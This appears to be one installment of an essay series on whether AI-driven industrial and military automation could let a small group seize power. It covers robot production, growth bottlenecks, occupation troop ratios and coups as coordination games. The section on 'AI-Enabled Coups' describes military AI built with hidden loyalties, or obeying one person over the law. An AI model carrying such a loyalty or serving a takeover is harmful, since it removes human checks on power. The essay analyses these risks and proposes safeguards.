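Raw materials would slow growth only a little at first. Binder expects copper and nickel mines to need two to three times as much capital per tonne over the first several doublings, but mining is such a small part of output that this barely changes the total. Oil is the exception, since building enough capital for a fourfold larger economy would use up most of the remaining oil. The economy would then have to burn more coal and gas, doing great harm to the climate, or switch to slower-growing sources such as solar and nuclear power.

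Some readers doubt that the national tables capture the industries that are hardest to expand. Commenters on Part 1 argued that advanced chips could hold back other industries because chip factories are complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required, so the economy could make up for the delay by building more chip factories. He conceded that a broader category in his data might hide the problem. The current memory chip shortage supports the commenters' view, at least for the first few years.

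Another commenter asked who would buy so much output. The replies were that rival owners might compete in an arms race, or that someone might want to remake the world to suit an ideology. Neither needs customers, so weak consumer demand would be a poor safeguard against a group that wanted power. A person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, made the more general criticism that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is fair, because the tables show how fast industry could grow without workers, but not when, or whether, anyone will be able to replace them.

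### Robots in production now

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots the world makes and how quickly that number is rising.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Industrial arm | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
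| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Humanoid robots have the fastest growth but the least reliable trend. Few are made, so production can double easily, and most buyers want them for research or publicity because they can't yet do much useful work. Industrial arms have done useful work for decades, and their production takes eight years to double.

A robot that could do most manual jobs would cause a surge in demand for robots, and wartime production gives some idea of how manufacturers would respond. American fighter output grew by 25% a year before the Second World War and by 180% a year during it. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing to a full industry, even with government funding. Denain and Rivière conclude that a comparable shock would shorten the doubling time of robot arms, drones and wheeled robots to between 10 and 16 months. That is close to Binder's figure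 for a fully automated economy, though the wartime growth relied on human workers and managers.

Production can't rise far until new factories open. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to its first trial cars in eight months, and Denain and Rivière consider six to nine months realistic in China regardless of cost. In most Western countries, building a factory takes two years or more, while converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months.

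The scarcest parts of humanoid robots are reducers, precision gears that turn a motor's speed into force at each joint. If every suitable reducer in the world went into humanoids, manufacturers could make about 500,000 robots a year, roughly 30 times as many as in 2025. Reducer makers could expand, since the work doesn't need clean rooms or the extreme precision of chipmaking.

Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The upper figure would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. If each robot worked day and night at human speed, 10 million of them could do the work of about 44 million people, or a little over 1% of the world's workforce. These estimates leave out robots that help to build other robots, which would speed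 up production after the first few waves. For those first few years, though, even a company with perfect robot software would depend on other people's factories.

### Weak links

Many economists expect AI to raise growth much less than this, because the tasks that machines can't do will hold back the rest. The economist William Baumol described part of the problem in the 1960s. A string quartet takes the same four players and the same half-hour to perform as it did in Beethoven's time, but factory workers now produce far more per hour. Musicians' pay must roughly keep up with pay elsewhere or they will find other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. As goods get cheaper, a growing share of spending goes to activities that improve slowly, which slows the growth of the whole economy.

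Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn this idea into a model in which every task is necessary, so output depends most on the scarcest ones, the weak links. Suppose AI could perform some group of tasks without limit and at no cost. Output would then be multiplied by

gain = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of GDP that now pays for those tasks, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. For σ below 1 the gain is finite. Software is about 2% of GDP, so with σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise output by only 2%. If AI took over mental work worth a third of GDP, output would rise by 50%. With σ at 0.3, their preferred value, it would rise by less than a fifth.

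Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to choose which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) agrees that such limits will keep AI's effect on growth small for some time, even if AI keeps improving rapidly.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If automation continues as it has in American business generally, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until about 2060. These forecasts rest on uncertain data, because they estimated past automation partly by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call heroic. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT's answers implied, their minimum estimate of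 how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects to the pace of automation they assume. Growth in their fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, whereas he expects at least 30% by then.

Binder replies that displaced workers can move to the tasks that remain. Suppose 100 people are divided equally among 20 essential tasks, and machines then take over 19 of the tasks. The five people on the last task would hold output at its old level, but if the other 95 joined them, output could rise twentyfold before the economy ran short of labour. Jones and Tonetti's formula assumes that nothing else changes, so it leaves out this movement. Their simulations do allow workers to move, and growth still accelerates slowly because so many tasks remain to be automated. The speed at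 which machines take over the last tasks therefore matters more than the formula. Workers would also need time to retrain, for example from accountant to electrician.

Cost disease also matters less to a group seeking power than to an economist measuring GDP. If haircuts and nursing came to make up most of GDP, it might grow only modestly while factories and drones multiplied. Binder measures physical output for this reason. Weak links within industry, such as a shortage of reducers or electricity, would still constrain such a group.

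Other reviews of the research fall between these positions. Trammell and Korinek (2023, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*) conclude that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, but automating research might not. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023, *Explosive growth from AI automation*) examined nine objections to the idea that AI could make growth about ten times faster. They judged most of the objections unlikely to be decisive, but thought high confidence in such growth was unwarranted, partly because of open questions about regulation and physical bottlenecks in production. Both reviews are about AI that can do nearly all human work, whereas Jones and Tonetti focus mainly on the long period before such AI exists.

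### Building for AI in 2026

The current boom shows how much money AI can already attract. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. This is 0.6% of world output and 77% more than in 2025. At that growth rate, spending would double about every 15 months.

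That happens to match the doubling time in Binder's model, but the process is different. The money comes from customers and investors, and most of it buys chips and data centres, which cannot build more of themselves. The spending is also split among four rivals. Together they invest less in a year than the $1 trillion Davidson's company starts with, and at this rate they would need about 550 years to accumulate $400 trillion.

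Electricity is a tighter limit than money in many places. The largest AI data centre in operation, xAI's Colossus 2, has a capacity of about 946 megawatts (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*), about as much as a large nuclear reactor supplies. *Queued Up* (Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2024) found that a typical US power plant completed in 2023 had applied to connect to the grid nearly five years earlier, compared with less than two years for one completed in 2008. Wires and substations took no longer to build than before. Most of the additional time went on studies, negotiations and waiting behind other applicants.

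xAI's first Colossus data centre, in Memphis, shows how much of this delay a determined company can avoid. xAI says it built the centre in 122 days in 2024. It used an empty factory and ran gas turbines on site instead of waiting for a full grid connection. Environmental groups complained that it was running the turbines without air-pollution permits, and in July 2025 the county approved 15 turbines. xAI saved years by treating the building, the power supply and the permits as separate problems, but it still had to buy turbines from outside suppliers.

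Turbines and transformers are now scarce too. Part 3 of Binder's series notes that buyers wait years for them because of earlier orders, not because each one takes that long to make. Neither physics nor government rules impose this wait. Manufacturers can shorten it by expanding, and a buyer can shorten its own wait by paying enough to move ahead of others, which helps the richest companies first.

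The physical minimum for construction time is much shorter than most actual delays. Concrete needs time to harden, furnace linings have to cure, and a new chip factory produces many faulty chips before its engineers have adjusted the process. The difference between eight months in Shanghai and two years in the West has more to do with permits, contractors and the distance to suppliers than with these physical limits. Binder's model of construction by AGI removes all regulatory time, but planning laws would still apply however fast an AI worked. The owner would need a government's consent or a different location. Binder expects another location to be easy to find, because any country that welcomed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours.

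Permits and reviews therefore constrain a private company in a country that enforces them, but they do little to constrain whoever controls the government. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might, for such reasons, have an advantage in industrial growth, and might lose the race to AGI but still win the race to build factories. A group that had seized a state could approve its own power stations and put its own orders first, so its only delay would be the months that construction physically takes.

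## Military force, distance and territory

A group that owned most of the world's factories could lose them to a group with a strong enough army, which would not need to build or buy any itself. Sceptics argue that armies weaken as they travel and that conquered people are hard to govern. There is considerable historical evidence for both claims, but neither applies to a group that seizes a state from the inside.

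### Strength that falls with distance

In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), the economist Kenneth Boulding assumed that a country's military strength is greatest at home and falls steadily with distance. He called the rate of decline the loss-of-strength gradient. *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) explains his diagram, which puts two countries on a line and marks the point between them where they are equally strong.

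Suppose the stronger country has a home strength of 100, the weaker has 60, and they are 100 units of distance apart. If both lose c units of strength for every unit of distance, they are equally strong at

x = 50 + 20/c

units from the stronger country's home. When c is 1, that point is at 70, where each has a strength of 30. When c is 0.5, it moves to 90. When c is 0.4, it reaches the weaker country's capital, and at any lower rate the stronger country would win even there. To win there with c still at 1, it would need a home strength of more than 160. Better transport can therefore do the work of a much larger army.

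Bases abroad have a similar effect. Boulding used the model to suggest, with many reservations, that the United States would gain more from placing forces in Europe than from adding to its total strength. *Dude, Where's My Conflict?* (Buhaug 2010) extends the gradient from wars between states to civil wars, where it implies that rebels will fight farther from the capital when the government is stronger.

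The model treats strength as a single number, which is hard to estimate before a war. *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design* (Wohlstetter, 1968) gives the example of June 1967, when Egypt had about 430 combat aircraft and Israel about 200. With Egypt's allies included, the odds against Israel looked close to four to one, yet Israel won within six days. Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, thought analysts could predict the outcome of a conflict fairly well when a few technical quantities decided it, but not the outcome of a war between large armies, where terrain, training and morale matter in every local fight.

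### What distance costs an army

Wohlstetter also denied that strength falls in proportion to distance. In *Strength, Interest and New Technologies* (1968), he argued that the long journey to a war is rarely the main difficulty. Ships carry supplies across oceans cheaply, but the port may have too few cranes and only one bad road inland. The United States could deliver four times as much to the border between Thailand and Laos from 8,500 miles away as China could from 450. If the Korean War had been 2,000 miles farther from America, its annual cost would have risen by less than 0.3%.

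Beyond the railway, each lorry delivers less as the distance to the front grows. Suppose a lorry carries 10 tonnes and can drive 300 km a day. If the front is 50 km from the railway, the lorry can make three return trips a day and deliver 30 tonnes. At 150 km it delivers 10 tonnes a day, and at 300 km it averages 5. An army that needs 3,000 tonnes of fuel, ammunition and food a day would need 100 lorries at 50 km and 600 at 300 km, without allowing for breakdowns or ambushes. In 2022 a Russian column about 60 km long stalled on its way to Kyiv, short of fuel and food, although it was less than 200 km from the border.

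Enemies attack supplies because an army cannot do without them. The US Army's *Sustain the Mission Project* (2009) estimated that in Afghanistan one person was killed or wounded for every 24 fuel convoys. Complicated weapons also need constant repair. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that only about 55% of America's F-35 fighters were fit to fly a mission, partly because of missing spare parts and slow repairs. Distance was not the cause, since most of the aircraft were at well-equipped bases, but a long supply route makes such shortages worse.

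Boulding later thought that distance was losing its importance. Military Wiki quotes him on "an enormous increase in the range of the deadly projectile" and on cheaper transport for armies. It also records the reply that these gains are temporary and that aircraft do not permanently replace ground troops. An air route that is cheap in peacetime, for example, becomes expensive once the enemy has good missiles.

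Nuclear missiles come closest to abolishing distance, and they give a weaker state a way to punish a conqueror. This protection depends on the missiles surviving a first strike. Wohlstetter's rule was that the number of weapons needed to destroy a protected target varies as

(typical miss distance)² / (explosive yield)^(2/3)

so aiming ten times more accurately saves as many weapons as making each a thousand times more powerful. He calculated that about 20 launch vehicles, each with ten accurate warheads, could destroy France's planned bombers and land-based missiles with 90% confidence. He admitted that submarines at sea were much harder to find, and France now relies mainly on them. A group with far better AI might look for ways to find submarines or shoot down missiles, but it would risk its own cities if it overestimated its success.

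### Holding a population

Destroying an enemy's army is easier than governing the people it defended. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, Quinlivan (1995) compared past cases and argued that the size of the force needed to keep order depends on the number of inhabitants, not the number of guerrillas, because troops and police have to protect and watch everybody.

| Case | Soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants |
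|---|---|
| American zone of Germany, planned constabulary after 1945 | 2.2 |
| United States, ordinary policing | 2.3 |
| Punjab, campaign against Sikh militants | 5.7 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 |
| Malaya, 1952 | about 20 |
| Northern Ireland | about 20 |

Later writers turned the last figure into a rule that an occupier needs 20 security personnel per 1,000 people. For a country of 340 million, roughly the population of the United States, that means 6.8 million, about five times the number of Americans on active military duty. If soldiers served six months and then had a year to rest and retrain, only a third would be in place at any time, so the occupier would need more than 20 million. The same ratio across a world of 8.2 billion people would require 164 million, several times the current size of all the world's armed forces combined.

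Quinlivan called his examples suggestive and did not claim that 20 troops per 1,000 people was a threshold. He said that enough troops were necessary for success but did not guarantee it. Researchers who collected more cases disagreed about whether troop density mattered. *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) reports that the Dupuy Institute's own study of 83 conflicts found no relation between density and outcome. The study did find that governments facing a popular uprising lost every time they had no more than five soldiers per insurgent, and won three-quarters of the time when they had at least ten. The Institute for Defense Analyses found that 20 to 25 troops per 1,000 people corresponded to a 50–60% chance of success, but only when it counted indecisive results as successes.

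Jeffrey Friedman's 2011 study of 171 insurgencies found no support for a threshold at 20 troops per 1,000 people. More troops per inhabitant did help in the area the government was trying to control, but not by much. In a model based on his results, going from 5 to 80 troops per 1,000 people raised the chance of success by less than 15%. This may be partly because governments send more soldiers to wars they are losing, which makes large forces look less useful than they are. RAND's *The Value and Limitations of Minimalist Stabilization Efforts* judges that large interventions seem to have better odds than small ones, though the odds are still daunting.

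So a force of 6.8 million could be larger than necessary, and it could still fail. The East India Company held India in the 1850s with fewer than three soldiers per 1,000 people, because local rulers, landowners and tax collectors worked with it. Brutality does not clearly reduce the number of troops needed. Quinlivan notes that the Punjab campaign involved hundreds of disappearances and summary executions, and India still deployed 115,000 men there. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies*, a separate analysis, finds that foreign forces trying to win people over have needed fewer troops per inhabitant than those relying on coercion.

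All these studies count people, but robots could reduce the number of people needed. A person can stand guard for only part of the week, so a robot that worked day and night might replace four or five people. About 1.5 million such robots could then supply the guard hours of 6.8 million people. Denain and Rivière think factories could be producing at least that many robots a year by the end of 2030. No robot can do the job yet, and much of the job is learning whom to trust, which guard hours do not measure.

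A group that no longer needed people's work could also govern much less. It might fence off mines, power stations and data centres and leave everyone else alone unless they interfered. That would take far fewer guards than an occupation, although long power lines and railways are easy to damage. The people outside the fences would keep their towns but lose any say over most of the economy.

### Seizing a state with few people

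A coup needs a tiny fraction of these numbers, because the plotters take over a working government along with its army, police and tax offices. 80,000 Hours gives three extreme examples, which involved 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and ten in Ghana.

The Gabonese case is weaker than it looks. 80,000 Hours dates it to 1963, but soldiers arrested President Léon M'ba in February 1964, and French paratroopers put him back in office within about two days. No Gabonese force had stopped the plotters. Their mistake was failing to account for France. In Dahomey, Major Maurice Kouandété overthrew President Christophe Soglo in December 1967, but another officer became president within days. In Ghana, by contrast, Jerry Rawlings took power in a coup on the last day of 1981 and stayed in office until 2001, after winning two elections in the 1990s.

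Naunihal Singh explains in *Seizing Power* (2014) how such small groups can win. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others will do. Most officers care less about who governs than about avoiding a battle with other soldiers and not ending up on the losing side. An officer's safest choice is therefore to do what he expects the rest of the army to do, whether that is accepting the coup or resisting it. Either expectation can fulfil itself, so the plotters try to make everyone believe that they have already won.

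Suppose an army has 100 brigades, the side with more than half of them wins, and ten brigades rebel. If the other 90 commanders think the ten are alone, the coup collapses, but if they think 60 have joined, most of them will join too. The outcome therefore depends on what the commanders hear in the first few hours, which is why plotters used to seize the radio station first. This also explains why senior commanders succeed more often than junior ones in Singh's data, since generals can call meetings and issue orders that make their success seem certain.

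A government can use the same mechanism. In February 1981, Spanish civil guards held the parliament in Madrid at gunpoint, and a general put tanks on the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos telephoned regional commanders and then appeared on television in uniform to support the constitution. Any commander who was waiting to see what the others would do could now expect them to back the king, and the coup failed by the next day.

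Soldiers can also frustrate a leader who already holds office. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had told them to drag legislators out. The troops did not, and 190 legislators voted to end martial law, which lasted about six hours.

Coups are very rare in mature democracies, as 80,000 Hours notes, and about half of all attempts fail. But a group that took over the United States or China would inherit nuclear weapons, foreign bases and a huge economy without fighting its way across any distance.

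### Forces that do not need to agree

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that military automation would remove the need for soldiers' consent. If machines did soldiers' work and obeyed whoever controlled them, a few people could stage a coup alone.

They describe several ways control could become that narrow. A government might build military systems to obey a head of state personally instead of the law. Developers might give systems a hidden loyalty that survived into later models. One group might also have sole access to AI that was much better at strategy, persuasion or hacking than anything its opponents had. 80,000 Hours adds that an extreme lead in such AI might let a group overpower a state without first controlling its army, but calls this more speculative.

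In Singh's terms, automated units do not choose a side by guessing who will win. Suppose 45 of the 100 brigades consist of machines that the plotters control. The plotters then need only six more for a majority, and every human commander knows it, so joining them looks much safer than before. Partial automation could therefore matter more in a coup than in a company, where the remaining employees can still stop the work. It could decide a coup even while most soldiers are still human.

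Automation could also make coups harder. Plotters could not frighten or bribe a machine that reliably refused illegal orders, and it would not join them for fear of ending up on the losing side. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that military systems follow the law, that independent experts check them for hidden loyalties, and that no single official control all of them. In the example, if four authorities each controlled about a quarter of the automated brigades, the plotters would start with 11 brigades instead of 45. Such rules have to be in place before one person controls most of the machines, because that person would have little reason to accept them.

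Armed forces have strong reasons to be careful with autonomous weapons, since an enemy could exploit a hidden loyalty or security flaw in them, but competition pushes them to be less careful. According to 80,000 Hours, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 30% chance that by 2030 a G20 member would field a lethal system that makes decisions without human involvement.

### The supply of an automated army

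Military machines that can operate without anyone's consent still need factories, electricity, spare parts and communications, all of which rivals can attack. The war in Ukraine is the best evidence of how much of this support they need, because both sides now use small drones in enormous numbers.

Ukraine's defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2025, roughly 12,000 a day. An operator steers an FPV drone using live video from its camera, usually straight into the target. Watling and Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research group, reported in February 2025 that drones caused 60–70% of the damage to Russian equipment, and that 60–80% of Ukraine's FPV drones never reached their targets. If 70% fail, each hit takes more than three drones on average, and a hit often doesn't destroy an armoured vehicle. An army that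 fights this way must replace its weapons continuously, so it depends on its factories from week to week.

Jamming causes many of the failures by cutting the radio link between drone and operator. Both armies responded with drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which nobody can jam but which limits their range. Software can also steer the drone for the last part of its flight. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, wrote in 2025 that this could raise the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Autonomy thus removes a weakness that sceptics count on. But an operator cannot call back a drone that flies without a link, so a commander who fears that his drones may not carry out orders as intended has to weigh that risk against the risk of jamming.

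Drones have not yet removed the need for people. An FPV team usually has a pilot and one or more helpers, and others build, repair, charge and carry the drones. Larger aircraft need far more people. The US Air Force said in 2011 that it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. Ukraine had to lower its conscription age from 27 to 25 in 2024 because it still needed soldiers in the trenches. Russia had a comparable number of drones to Ukraine but gained only about 1% of Ukraine's territory in 2025. Cheap drones have so far made it easier to stop an advance than to take and hold ground.

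Attacks on factories work less well than the objection requires. In 2024 Ukraine began striking the industrial zone at Yelabuga, over 1,000 km inside Russia, where Russia makes Iranian-designed long-range drones. Production continued to grow, and in September 2025 Russia launched about 810 drones and decoys in a single night. Dependence on foreign suppliers may be a greater weakness. Russia and Ukraine both rely on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics, and the motors contain rare-earth magnets, in which China has a near-monopoly.

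*The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* reports an experiment based on a model that combines Boulding's gradient with economies of scale in violence. Raising the fixed cost of entering a conflict made it more likely that one side held a territory exclusively. Drones that cost a few hundred dollars keep the entry cost low, so many groups can resist. An army that depended on frontier AI, advanced chips and automated factories would be expensive to start but cheap to enlarge, which would favour whoever built one first.

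The strength of the supply objection depends on how long the fighting lasts. A war of conquest takes months or years, which gives enemies time to bomb power stations, cut cables and stop selling magnets. But a coup may be over in a day, and the plotters would use machines that the state had already built and charged. If they won, they would also control the factories and repair shops. Gabon's plotters lost because France could send troops almost at once, but a group that seized a nuclear-armed state would have less to fear from foreign troops.

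### Private wealth against a state

Some states have turned on their richest citizens instead of protecting their property. In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia, and his company Yukos produced about a fifth of the country's oil. The police arrested him that October after he had funded opposition politics. The state then demanded more back tax than Yukos could pay, and most of the company's assets went to the state-owned Rosneft. Khodorkovsky used his money to hire lawyers and win sympathy abroad, but he could not stop the armed police or the courts that worked with them.

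Seizing a business is easier than running it. In 1951 Iran nationalised the oilfields and huge refinery of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. The company withdrew its engineers, and together with other Western firms it controlled most of the tankers and access to most of the customers. Britain enforced a boycott, and Iran's oil output fell by more than 90%. In 1953 Britain and the United States helped to overthrow the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. The company could not have defeated Iran by itself, and relied on the support of a more powerful state as well as on tankers and customers that Iran could not seize.

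A dominant AI company would resemble both cases. Its data centres are easy to find and cannot move, and a government can cut off their electricity within minutes. If the government sent in the police, it would hold the buildings but might lack the staff to run the models, and the company might keep copies of them abroad. If hospitals, banks and ministries relied on those models, switching them off would hurt the government too, though a ruler who felt threatened might do it anyway.

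A government will find it harder to use force against a company that its own forces depend on. In 2022 Elon Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, so a private owner decided where a state at war could use its weapons. A company that supplied the software for a whole army would have more power, because the state could not safely use that army against the company. The United States has leverage over Musk that Ukraine did not have, because his companies need American launch licences and government contracts.

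Hadshar pointed out in her interview with Qureshi that protecting a state from its suppliers can remove a check on the state. Audits that find hidden loyalties would stop a company from using military AI to stage a coup, but they would also stop a well-meaning company from including a way to disable its systems if a government abused them. Closer government oversight of AI companies also makes a coup by a company harder but a coup by the government easier.

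Economic dominance would therefore be unlikely to survive opposition from a determined state unless the owners had foreign protection, controlled something the state could not replace, or had already captured the state. Other states are the remaining check on power, and Hadshar thinks they have been an important one. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and Soviet citizens could see their country falling behind its rivals. A power that ruled the whole world would have no such rivals and no distant frontier to defend.
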